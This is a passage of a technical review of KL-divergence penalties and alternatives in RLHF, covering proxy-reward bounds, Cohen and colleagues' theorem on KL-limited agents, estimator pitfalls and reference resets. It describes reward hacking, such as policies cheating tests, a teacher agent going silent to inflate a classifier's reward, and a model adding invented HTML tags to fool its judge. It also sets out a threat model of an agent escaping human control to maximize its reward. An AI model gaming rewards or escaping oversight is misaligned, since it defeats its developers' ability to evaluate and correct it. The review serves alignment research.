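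Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use χ² to obtain a guarantee about true reward. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have some correlation r under the base policy, which plays the role of the reference. Measuring all gains in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

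The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The average of any quantity can change by at most √χ² of its standard deviations, which limits how much of the proxy gain can come from the remainder. With a correlation of r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any true gain because the bound is negative.

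Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare the distributions of states and actions that the trained policy and the base policy encounter over time. They train a second network to estimate this penalty. The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each situation, but small changes in action can add up to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy rewarded for saving money gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

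The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher numbers are better, and those for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions only | KL, states and actions | χ², states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
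| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions only | 16.94 |

Every penalty was far better than none. In glucose control, nearly all of the further improvement came from including states in the penalty, while in the gridworld most of it came from using χ² instead of KL. For a chatbot that gives a single response, including states makes no difference, and the advantage of χ² over KL was smaller than the variation between runs. These results use the best coefficient for each penalty, which developers can't identify without access to the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between states and actions to matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

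In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1 and a function of χ² at order 2. They prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the gain in reward, even for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. Under an order-2 limit, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows linearly with its reward above some threshold, rather than exponentially as it does under KL.

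To give a proxy reward heavy tails, they raised its scores to powers as high as 10 while keeping their sign and order. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With a Rényi divergence of order 2 to 10 instead, it typically rose and leveled off. The same pattern appeared when they trained a policy to find strings of tokens to which a reward model wrongly gives very high scores. However, they used a penalty coefficient of 1 throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL. Part of the advantage may therefore come from a stronger penalty rather than a better kind of penalty.

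### Pass-or-fail rewards

When the reward comes from a check that a response passes or fails, it is always 0 or 1, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed and catastrophic Goodhart can't occur. The law for preference data doesn't apply either, since no reward model is learning from comparisons. Collecting more training data doesn't fix a flaw in a fixed set of tests.

The favorable result about independent errors doesn't apply to a check, because a check can give undeserved credit only to a wrong response, so its errors depend on quality. This matters more on harder tasks. In the earlier programming example, where the reference cheats the tests 1% of the time, the correlation between passing and being correct is 0.94 on the task it solves honestly 9% of the time, but 0.30 on the harder task, which it solves honestly 0.1% of the time.

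Over-optimization can still lower quality if cheating is harmful enough, and a code base full of fake solutions could easily be worse than one with visible failures. On the harder task, a policy that always passes and keeps the reference's odds of honest solutions to cheats is honest 9% of the time and cheats 91% of the time, at a KL of 4.5 nats. Honest solutions become 91 times as common, but if a cheat does as much harm as an honest solution does good, the average value of a response falls from about −0.01 to −0.82.

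The penalty doesn't distinguish honest solutions that pass the check from cheats that pass it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an analysis of training on verifiable rewards with imperfect checks, makes the general point that a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. Replacing KL with χ² would not solve this. An honest solution that the reference finds once in a thousand attempts is rarer than the cheat, so a penalty on large probability ratios makes the honest solution at least as hard to learn.

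One alternative tries to influence the direction in which the policy moves. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes penalizing the size of the reward's gradient, which measures how sharply the expected reward changes with the model's parameters. The penalty is meant to keep training in flat regions, where the reward tends to be more accurate. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty. It kept models from focusing too much on the format of their answers when math rewards were rule-based, and from exploiting the grader when a language model graded the math. The theory is less secure for text. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that the link between flatness and accuracy relies on assumptions such as continuous actions, but a language model chooses among separate tokens.

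## When the reference only approximates the people it imitates

A language model is an imperfect copy of the people whose text it learned from, and a KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to that copy. Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove that a policy can stay close to the copy without staying close to the people, and that the problem is worst in new situations, where the copy has little relevant data to draw on.

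### Two small divergences and an infinite one

Pretraining reduces KL(people, model), the forward KL from human text to the model, and the penalty limits KL(policy, model). But the safety argument depends on KL(policy, people) being small, since that would keep the policy from doing things people almost never do. Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so KL(policy, people) can be large even when the other two are small.

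Cohen and colleagues use a biased coin to prove that a policy can match a close approximation of people and still have infinite KL divergence from people. Suppose heads stands for something people never do, and the model gives it a probability of 1%. KL(people, model) is then −ln(0.99), or about 0.01 nats. If the trained policy is identical to the model, KL(policy, model) is zero. But the policy still does something people never do 1% of the time, so KL(policy, people) is infinite. The same is true if the model gives heads any other probability above zero.

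Correcting the 1% error would improve the model's average prediction by only 0.01 nats, so pretraining does little to remove it. Reinforcement learning can then raise the error to 50% with a KL divergence of 1.6 nats from the reference.

### Simple behavior in new situations

Errors of this kind remain a problem even for an ideal predictor, according to the paper's main theorem. The predictor assigns a weight to every computer program that could be generating people's actions. The starting weight halves with every extra bit of program length, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data comes in. This is Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that no real computer can run exactly.

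Now let an agent maximize some utility function, such as total reward, under a limit on its KL from this predictor. Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as being one action away from sending an email to the White House. The proof then goes as follows:

1. For every program that models the people, there is a longer program that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues near-maximal utility. The extra length covers a description of E, a description of the utility function, a number that determines when the search for a good policy can stop, and a fixed amount of code for the search. Call the total Δ bits.
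2. Until E happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favor either one. The longer program keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the shorter one.
3. Adding up over all programs, at least 2^−Δ of the predictor's total weight is on the prediction that people will pursue near-maximal utility from now on.
4. If the agent does exactly that, no sequence of its actions is more than 2^Δ times as likely as the predictor expected. Its KL from the predictor is therefore at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, for the rest of its life.

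This is the usual KL penalty for making a rare behavior certain. The agent incurs it only once, because each further action of the same kind is evidence for the programs that predicted it. The bound holds even if the people would never have acted this way. Capping probability ratios, as in quantilization, doesn't remove the problem, because a cap of 2^Δ also permits this policy.

The theorem is that the KL limit permits a near-optimal policy. Cohen and colleagues separately assume, based on earlier work, that such a policy would be dangerous. They have in mind an agent that could get the most reward by escaping human control and setting its own reward to the maximum. "Add up the rewards" is a very short utility function, so it contributes little to Δ.

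They also call the fixed part of Δ small, since it only has to cover a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. But it may not be so small in nats. Even 125 bytes of code is 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, which a limit of 20 nats over an agent's whole life would rule out. Developers usually penalize each nat instead of setting a lifetime limit, though. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty for 693 nats would be about 14 units of reward, applied once, while the gains from the switch could continue indefinitely. Even under a lifetime limit, an agent with no urgent need to act can imitate people until E happens and save its allowed divergence for that moment.

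The predictor alone would rarely behave like this, because the programs that switch have little weight. The danger comes from optimizing on top of it. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction.

### Why more data helps so little

More training data makes the predictor more accurate, but it raises the theorem's bound only by making unprecedented events harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new event in your second month of life with the simplest new event of the past month. The recent one takes longer to describe, but probably not much longer. Similarly, developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets but still encounter road conditions missing from their data.

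They prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the amount of data and the logarithm of that logarithm. The proof uses events of the form "it is now step T". However much time has passed, some future step number has a very short description, such as 10 to the power of a googol.

That step might come long after the lifetime of any real agent, which would make this result less alarming. But an agent that can't wait needs only slightly more KL divergence. A standard code for whole numbers describes n in about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, plus a constant. With this code, describing the current step takes about 35 nats after a trillion steps and about 42 after a thousand trillion, so a thousandfold increase in data adds only 7 nats to the safe threshold.

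### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Results about Solomonoff induction may not apply to neural networks. Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, that networks generalize well because they roughly share Solomonoff induction's bias toward short programs. They also looked for the same pattern in Mixtral-8x7B, a strong open base model at the time.

The experiment used a conversation between a teacher and a student. The agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a classifier rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. An episode ended after 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference policy, with no supervised fine-tuning, so this was an unusually direct test of anchoring to a pretrained model. The agent was a small network that took Mixtral's internal activations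 as input and adjusted its next-token probabilities.

The researchers first tried the usual KL penalty, with a fixed penalty per nat, but couldn't make it work. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the penalty had little effect, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They switched to a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats for each episode. At each token, the network determined how much of the remaining budget to use, and the researchers raised the total budget gradually from zero during the first half of training.

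With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. This increases the total reward because rewards add up and empty exchanges are short, so more of them fit in an episode. If an ordinary exchange took 40 tokens and an empty one took 8, an episode would have room for six ordinary replies, worth at most 6 points, or 32 empty ones, worth 16. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, it couldn't change the spacing or guarantee silence within the budget, but it used almost the whole budget to move toward silence and partly succeeded.

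Most of the KL divergence accumulated in the first few replies. After several empty replies, Mixtral itself assigns a higher probability to another, so continuing to send them adds almost nothing to the KL. This matches the one-time KL increase in the theorem.

The researchers then trained the agents further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the average KL per token. Empty replies were still about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because more of each conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think in terms of total KL rather than KL per token.

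They also used GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of pairs in which it chose the first of the two teachers named, with margins of error of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Which teacher is ... | 20 nats or base model | 10 nats or base model | 20 nats or 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| better? | 11.3% | 15.3% | 17.7% |
| more complex or unpredictable? | 4.0% | 29.0% | 14.3% |

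The judge was a fairly weak model, but the preferences are lopsided and plausible, since a silent teacher isn't much use. The results come from only six agents. The researchers trained seven and discarded one of the four with 10 nats because it earned much less reward than the others.

It is less clear that the reference was at fault. Even if the reference were a perfect model of people, 10 nats would be enough for the agent to always do something that people do one time in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from real people while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Mixtral learned from text, which probably includes blank templates and broken transcripts,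 so a run of empty turns could be a reasonable prediction of text but a poor prediction of how teachers behave.

The experiment also doesn't test one step of the theory, as the researchers acknowledge. The theory requires near-optimal policies to be simple because they are optimal, as when a short program searches for whatever gets the most reward. Silence was simple and probably optimal for this reward, but it wasn't simple because it was optimal. The experiment does support the claim that an optimizer can redirect a base model to a simple behavior with little KL divergence from it.

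On LessWrong, one reader of the paper by Cohen and colleagues compared the result to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. In both cases, an optimizer finds a bad output close to a normal one. The reader suggested checking whether a response looks normal at several scales, including in a high-level summary. "The teacher ignored the student throughout" would stand out in a summary even if each empty line looked likely given the lines before it. The reader hadn't tested this, and noted that strange behavior might not always have an improbable summary.

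### Why KL is still better than total variation distance

Cohen and colleagues find total variation distance, which is based on plain differences between probabilities, much worse than KL, and they don't blame the problem on the choice of KL. They prove that under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximize expected utility, even if the reference is a perfect copy of trustworthy people.

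Moving 10% of the probability uses the same amount of total variation wherever it goes, so the best use of a total variation limit is to move it all to the highest-scoring behavior. 10% of the time, the policy could then do something that people would never do. The same change would use 2.4 nats of KL divergence if the reference showed that behavior once in a trillion times, and no finite KL limit would allow it if the reference never did. But an open-minded Bayesian predictor can't give simple behavior such low probabilities in new situations.

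### An imitator that asks for help

They propose keeping the KL limit but changing the reference to a pessimistic imitator, which comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its hypotheses about a person. The pessimistic one keeps only the leading hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. A hypothesis is leading if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of all hypotheses with equal or greater weight, including itself.

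Suppose there are two leading hypotheses about how an office worker handles an email. One predicts a 70% chance of replying and a 30% chance of waiting. The other predicts a 60% chance of replying, a 30% chance of waiting and a 10% chance of deleting the email. The imitator replies with probability 60%, waits with probability 30% and never deletes the email. With the remaining 10% probability, it asks the worker what to do.

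If the true hypothesis is among the leading ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. For any policy, the log ratio to the imitator is then at least as large as the log ratio to the person, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}, \text{person}) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}, \text{imitator})$$

A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person, which closes the gap in the coin example. Cohen and colleagues summarize the new rule as "Don't do anything I might never do". Such a policy must also sometimes decline to act, because the imitator may rule out every available action.

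The guarantee depends on α being small compared with w, the true hypothesis's initial weight. The true hypothesis stays among the leading ones with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million, guaranteeing a 99% probability requires α to be at most 10⁻⁸. Developers would have to guess w. The true hypothesis also has to be in the set, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic.

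Requests for help become rarer over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubed probabilities of asking, summed over all time, have a finite expected total of at most roughly 24/(α³w) times the number of possible actions. With the values above, 24/(α³w) is about 2.4 × 10³¹, so the theorem guarantees an eventual decline but not one on a human timescale.

In a toy example, the imitator did much better than that bound. It stood in for a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, and it had about half a million hypotheses about the agent's habits. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or about 4% of the times a client wanted a restaurant, and no client ever quit. But the hypotheses included the true one and were few enough to search exactly.

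Cohen presented the imitator on the Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). Paul Christiano objected there that some hypotheses predict a person perfectly until a critical moment and then predict something catastrophic, much like the longer programs in the theorem. He thought that specifying the true hypothesis might take 100 bits more than specifying one of these. The true hypothesis would then start with about 10³⁰ times less weight, and any requirement proportional to that ratio would be impractical. Cohen expected the true hypothesis to be simpler, since a treacherous program has to compute both what the person would do and when to deviate. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines, for example if it finds the subroutine by a search, but neither had a way to measure the difference in complexity.

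Christiano also suspected that efficient algorithms, including neural networks, run only one hypothesis most of the time. The imitator has to compare many, which is the main practical obstacle. Cohen and colleagues knew of no tractable way to approximate the imitator, so they couldn't test it as a reference policy. They mentioned using several models as the leading hypotheses, but hesitated to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility.

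Even if the approach worked, it would limit what an AI could do. A LessWrong reader objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another answered that if we can infer from past rewards what to reward in a new situation, we can probably infer from past behavior what is normal there. A reply gave curing malaria as a counterexample, because people would easily recognize it as good even if no person would think of the steps toward it. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this and hope for somewhat superhuman performance that isn't catastrophic, rather than the best possible performance.

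### Later attempts

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the same fact about new situations to make an agent cautious. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from change. When something unprecedented happens, it can't rule out that −L will follow, so its estimate of future reward falls and a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that for a large enough L, the optimizer is never the first to trigger a given simple event. The required L doubles with each additional bit in the event's description. The agent also avoids good new events as well as bad ones, and it isn't computable, though they suggest that existing machine learning methods might approximate it.

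Other researchers have studied asking for help without Solomonoff induction. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general an algorithm must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard sense, the rate of asking can fall to zero while the agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on the rule that the agent asks whenever its current situation is too far from earlier ones in which it asked. Applying this rule to a language model would first require a useful measure of distance between situations.

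*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that developers can already run. It draws a candidate output from one of several models and tends to accept it only if enough of the other models give it a similar probability. After R failed attempts, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the safest models in the group. If each of those models would plant a security hole once in a million outputs, the combined system with R = 10 would do so at most once in 100,000.

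Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may agree on so little that the system would often abstain. Their experiments use synthetic distributions and image generation. The method also depends on some of the models being safe, and it can't remove an error they all share. If the theorem about new situations applies to real models, all of them might give too much probability to the same simple behavior.

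*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead makes the reward model pessimistic by fine-tuning it to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses. KL regularization greatly improved results with an ordinary reward model, but training without it did better with the pessimistic one. This method addresses errors in the reward rather than the reference, and a policy trained without KL regularization has no explicit tie to a model of human text.

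## How the penalty is computed in practice, and what else limits drift

To use a KL penalty, developers must estimate an average over all the responses a model could write, then use that estimate to update the model's parameters. Several widely used implementations get the second step wrong, so a model that its developers describe as trained with a KL penalty may have had a different penalty from the usual one, or in effect none.

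### In the reward or in the loss

Training changes the parameters by following a gradient, which gives the direction in which some quantity rises fastest. The gradient of the expected reward is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of

$$r(x, y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y|x)$$

Each sampled response becomes more or less likely in proportion to its reward, usually after the algorithm subtracts an average reward to reduce noise.

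PPO-based RLHF subtracts the penalty from the reward. Each token gets a penalty of β times its log ratio, and the reward model's score is added at the last token. The software treats the result as a constant, so it doesn't differentiate the penalty. PPO also credits each token with the rewards that come after it, so the penalty can discourage an ordinary-looking token that leads to text that is improbable under the reference policy.

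GRPO instead adds an estimate of the KL to the loss, and the software differentiates that estimate automatically. The penalty then acts on each token separately and ignores a token's effect on later ones. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses but does not rescale the separate KL term. The same β can therefore produce a stronger or weaker penalty in the loss than in the reward.

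### Three estimates and their gradients

John Schulman, who led the development of PPO, described three ways to estimate KL from samples in a 2020 blog post. For a response sampled from the policy π, they are

$$k_1 = \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad k_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2, \qquad k_3 = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1 + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

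The software estimates the KL divergence for each token and adds up the estimates. The estimator k1 is correct on average but noisy, and it is negative whenever the policy gives a response less probability than the reference does. k2 is less noisy and never negative, but its average is slightly off. k3 adds a term to k1 that averages zero, so it is also correct on average. The term usually cancels much of the noise and keeps k3 from being negative. k3 therefore looks like the best choice, and GRPO uses it.

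A good estimate of KL can still have the wrong gradient, because KL depends on the policy in two ways. The policy determines the probability ratio for each response, and it also determines how often each response comes up. Software that differentiates an estimate takes the samples as given, so it accounts only for the ratio. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out the consequences for responses sampled from the current policy:

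- **k1 in the loss has no effect on average.** The reference doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, so it drops out and leaves only ∇log π. The average of ∇log π is Σ π ∇log π = ∇ Σ π, which is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. What remains is noise.
- **k2 in the loss gives the gradient of the reverse KL.** Differentiating the square gives log(π/π_ref) ∇log π, which is also what k1 gives in the reward.
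- **k3 in the loss gives the gradient of the forward KL.** The average is −Σ π_ref ∇log π, so the penalty pulls toward the reference but measures the divergence in the other direction.

Tang and Munos call the effect of k3 incidental, because it comes entirely from the term that Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any constant leaves the estimate correct on average but scales the penalty's strength by the same constant. If the constant is zero, k3 becomes k1 and the penalty disappears.

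The business-plan example from the first section shows the difference. The reference gives the candid reply 90% of the time, and the trained policy gives the candid and flattering replies equally often. The last two rows of the table show how fast the penalty appears to rise as the log-odds of flattery increase. This rate, which should be 0.55, determines how hard the penalty pulls the policy back.

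| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from a candid reply | −0.59 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Estimate from a flattering reply | 1.61 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Average estimate (true KL 0.51) | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Pull toward the reference, in the loss | 0 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Pull toward the reference, in the reward | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

k3 does especially badly in the reward because it is never negative. If a reply has become rarer than it was under the reference, k1 gives a refund that encourages the policy to bring it back. k3 gives a penalty instead, which can make the reply rarer still.

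### What changes when the penalty is a forward KL

When k3 is used in the loss, its gradient differs most from the correct one when the policy is far from the reference. If a response has become a million times as likely as under the reference, the correct gradient has a weight of log(1,000,000), or 13.8, while the k3 weight is 1 − π_ref/π, which never exceeds 1. If a response has become a thousand times less likely, the correct weight is −6.9 and the k3 weight is −999. k3 therefore only weakly discourages behavior that was rare under the reference, and it preserves old behavior through rare samples with huge weights, which makes training noisy.

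The optimal policy also changes. Tang and Munos give the optimum under a forward-KL penalty as

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Consider again a response that the reference gives once in a billion times and whose reward is 1 point higher than that of every other response. At β = 0.05, the tilted reference distribution gives it about a third of the time. The forward-KL optimum gives it 95% of the time. If the response were a billion times rarer under the reference, the tilted reference distribution would give it about once in two billion responses, but the forward-KL optimum would still give it 95% of the time. Forward KL averages over the reference's own responses, so it hardly matters how improbable the new response was.

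This is a serious problem for the safety argument, which relies on reverse KL being large for behavior that the reference almost never shows. But the calculation treats the whole response as a single choice, while real implementations sum k3 over the tokens the policy generated. Tang and Munos point out that the resulting gradient doesn't match that of any standard divergence between whole responses. Training would also almost never sample a response this rare.

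### Experiments with the different versions

Tang and Munos first tested the estimators on a problem with 100 possible actions, where they could compute the exact gradient. When they tried to minimize KL alone, using k1 in the loss increased the KL, probably because the noise moved the policy at random. Using k3 reduced the KL, but more slowly than the correct gradient. When they added a reward, k3 led the policy to the forward-KL optimum.

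In language models, the choice between k3 and the correct gradient mattered more at high KL. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on math problems with β at 0.001, the two gave about the same reward at a given KL. They suggest this is because forward and reverse KL are similar when two policies are close. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the two policies started much further apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, while k3 made little progress. Gradients that also included each token's effect on later tokens did even better.

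Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter math model with β set to 0.5. With k1 in the loss, the training curves were almost indistinguishable from those of a run without a penalty. Both k2 and k3 limited drift from the reference, k2 more than k3. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a worse failure in language models that generate text by diffusion. Training became completely unstable with k1 in the loss but remained stable with k2.

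Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems, using k1 and k3 in either the reward or the loss, with β between 0.05 and 1. Some runs were unstable with k1 in the loss, and k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. The other two combinations were stable, but k1 in the reward produced better models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen averaged about 6% on math and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, it averaged about 16% on math and 4% on the science questions.

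These results are about skills and stability, not values. But they matter for any comparison between models trained with and without the penalty, because a run with k1 in the loss should be counted among those without it. Published formulas don't always show which version a team used. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the training library verl has an option that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2.

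DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, corrected the estimator in one of its own models. The responses in a training batch come from a slightly older policy, π_old, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies k3 for each token by the ratio of the current probability to the old one:

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,k_3$$

This fixes the gradient for each token. Averaged over samples from the old policy, the product equals the reverse KL exactly, and the old policy stays fixed during differentiation, so the ratio supplies the missing part of the gradient. DeepSeek said it made the change to address instability. When the current policy gave a token far less probability than the reference did, the original k3 produced enormous weights, and the resulting noisy updates gradually made the model's samples worse. The correction still doesn't account for a token's effect on later tokens.

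### Replacing the reference during training

Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the frozen copy with a copy of the current policy, a step known as a reference reset. NVIDIA used resets to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for much longer than usual, on math, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the procedure:

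1. Train with a small KL penalty (β = 0.0001) while monitoring KL, the variety of the outputs, response length and scores on a validation set.
2. When validation scores drop sharply or stop improving, make a recent snapshot of the policy the new reference.
3. Clear the optimizer's state, which holds running averages of past gradients.
4. Resume training, in some cases with new data or different settings.

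The full recipe had eight runs and took about 16,000 GPU-hours. Compared with the starting model, average scores rose by 14.7% on math, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. One reset restored coding performance after a sharp decline. But NVIDIA also added data, changed the rewards and varied the number and length of responses between runs, so it's unclear how much the resets contributed to the final gains.

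NVIDIA's explanation is that the KL term increasingly dominates the loss as the policy moves away from the reference, which leaves little room for further learning. This is a bit surprising with such a small β, since even a KL of 100 nats would be equivalent to only 0.01 units of reward. The KL term could still dominate if a few tokens had extremely large k3 values. NVIDIA reports using the k3 estimator, although Liu and colleagues write that ProRL, a closely related NVIDIA project, used k2.

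*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* offers a rival explanation. If the only problem were an overly strong penalty, lowering β should work just as well as resetting the reference. In theory the two are even equivalent. Each round of training multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), so after k rounds the optimal policy is

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

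where π_ref is the original reference. This is the optimum of a single penalty measured from the original model, with a coefficient of β/k.

The researchers tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. Five rounds with resets at β = 0.3 should match one long run at β = 0.06. The two reached similar scores on the reward model used in training, but resets gave a much higher gold score. No fixed β matched the resets. A β that decreased over time did better than a fixed one, but still not as well as resets. With resets, a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% with an ordinary penalty. Resets also helped two of the other three models, by 8 and 16 percentage points, and made almost no difference for the third.

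Their explanation is that the resets have the same effect as the gradient penalty they propose, leading training toward flat regions where the reward model tends to be more accurate. Within each round, the gradient spiked and then shrank once the reward had leveled off, and the reward model's error fell with it. This fits the theory, but it is a correlation, observed in summarization with a learned reward model. The theory may not explain NVIDIA's results, which came mostly from verifiable rewards.

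The gradient penalty is a more direct way to reach such regions. The software computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference to estimate how to make the gradient smaller. In one set of math experiments, this increased the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase next to the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses. The table compares the results with those of a KL penalty. The instruction figures are how often a judge model preferred the trained model's response to a reference response, and the math figures are accuracy on grade-school problems.

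| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Math with rule-based reward, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Math with rule-based reward, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Math with a model as judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
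| Math with a model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty helped when the reward came from a model that the policy could exploit, and it was useless or harmful when a rule checked the answers. In the most extreme case, training against a judge without the penalty reduced accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. One of the smaller models learned to get higher scores from its judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

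The gradient penalty outperformed the KL penalty in every comparison, but the comparisons put the KL penalty at a disadvantage. The researchers placed it in the loss and didn't tune β for the math tasks, but tried two learning rates for the gradient penalty. A well-tuned k1 penalty in the reward might have done better. The gradient penalty also does nothing to keep a policy near a model of human text, so it can replace the KL penalty for keeping the reward accurate but not for anchoring the model to its earlier behavior.

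Reference resets weaken that anchor too, because after a reset the penalty no longer measures divergence from the original model. Suppose the reference is reset after each round of training, and each round makes some behavior ten times as common. Five rounds would take it from one in a million responses to one in ten. The KL divergence from the current reference would be at most 0.15 nats in any round and would total only 0.16 nats over all five, but the final policy would be 1.06 nats from the original. A sixth round could make the behavior universal while moving the policy 2.3 nats from its latest reference, which would put it 13.8 nats from the original. A reset also makes whatever the policy has learned so far part of the reference, so if the policy has learned to cheat on tests, the penalty then helps to preserve the cheating.

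An earlier method, Elastic Reset, pulls the policy back instead of moving the reference forward. It periodically replaces the policy with an average of its recent versions, then restarts that average from the initial model.

### Limits on each update

PPO and GRPO also limit how far the policy can move from the policy that generated the current batch of responses. This limit is separate from the reference penalty, and a training run can use either one without the other. For each token, let ρ be the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the sampling policy, and let A be the advantage, which measures how much better the response did than expected. PPO maximizes the average of

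$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\epsilon,\ 1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

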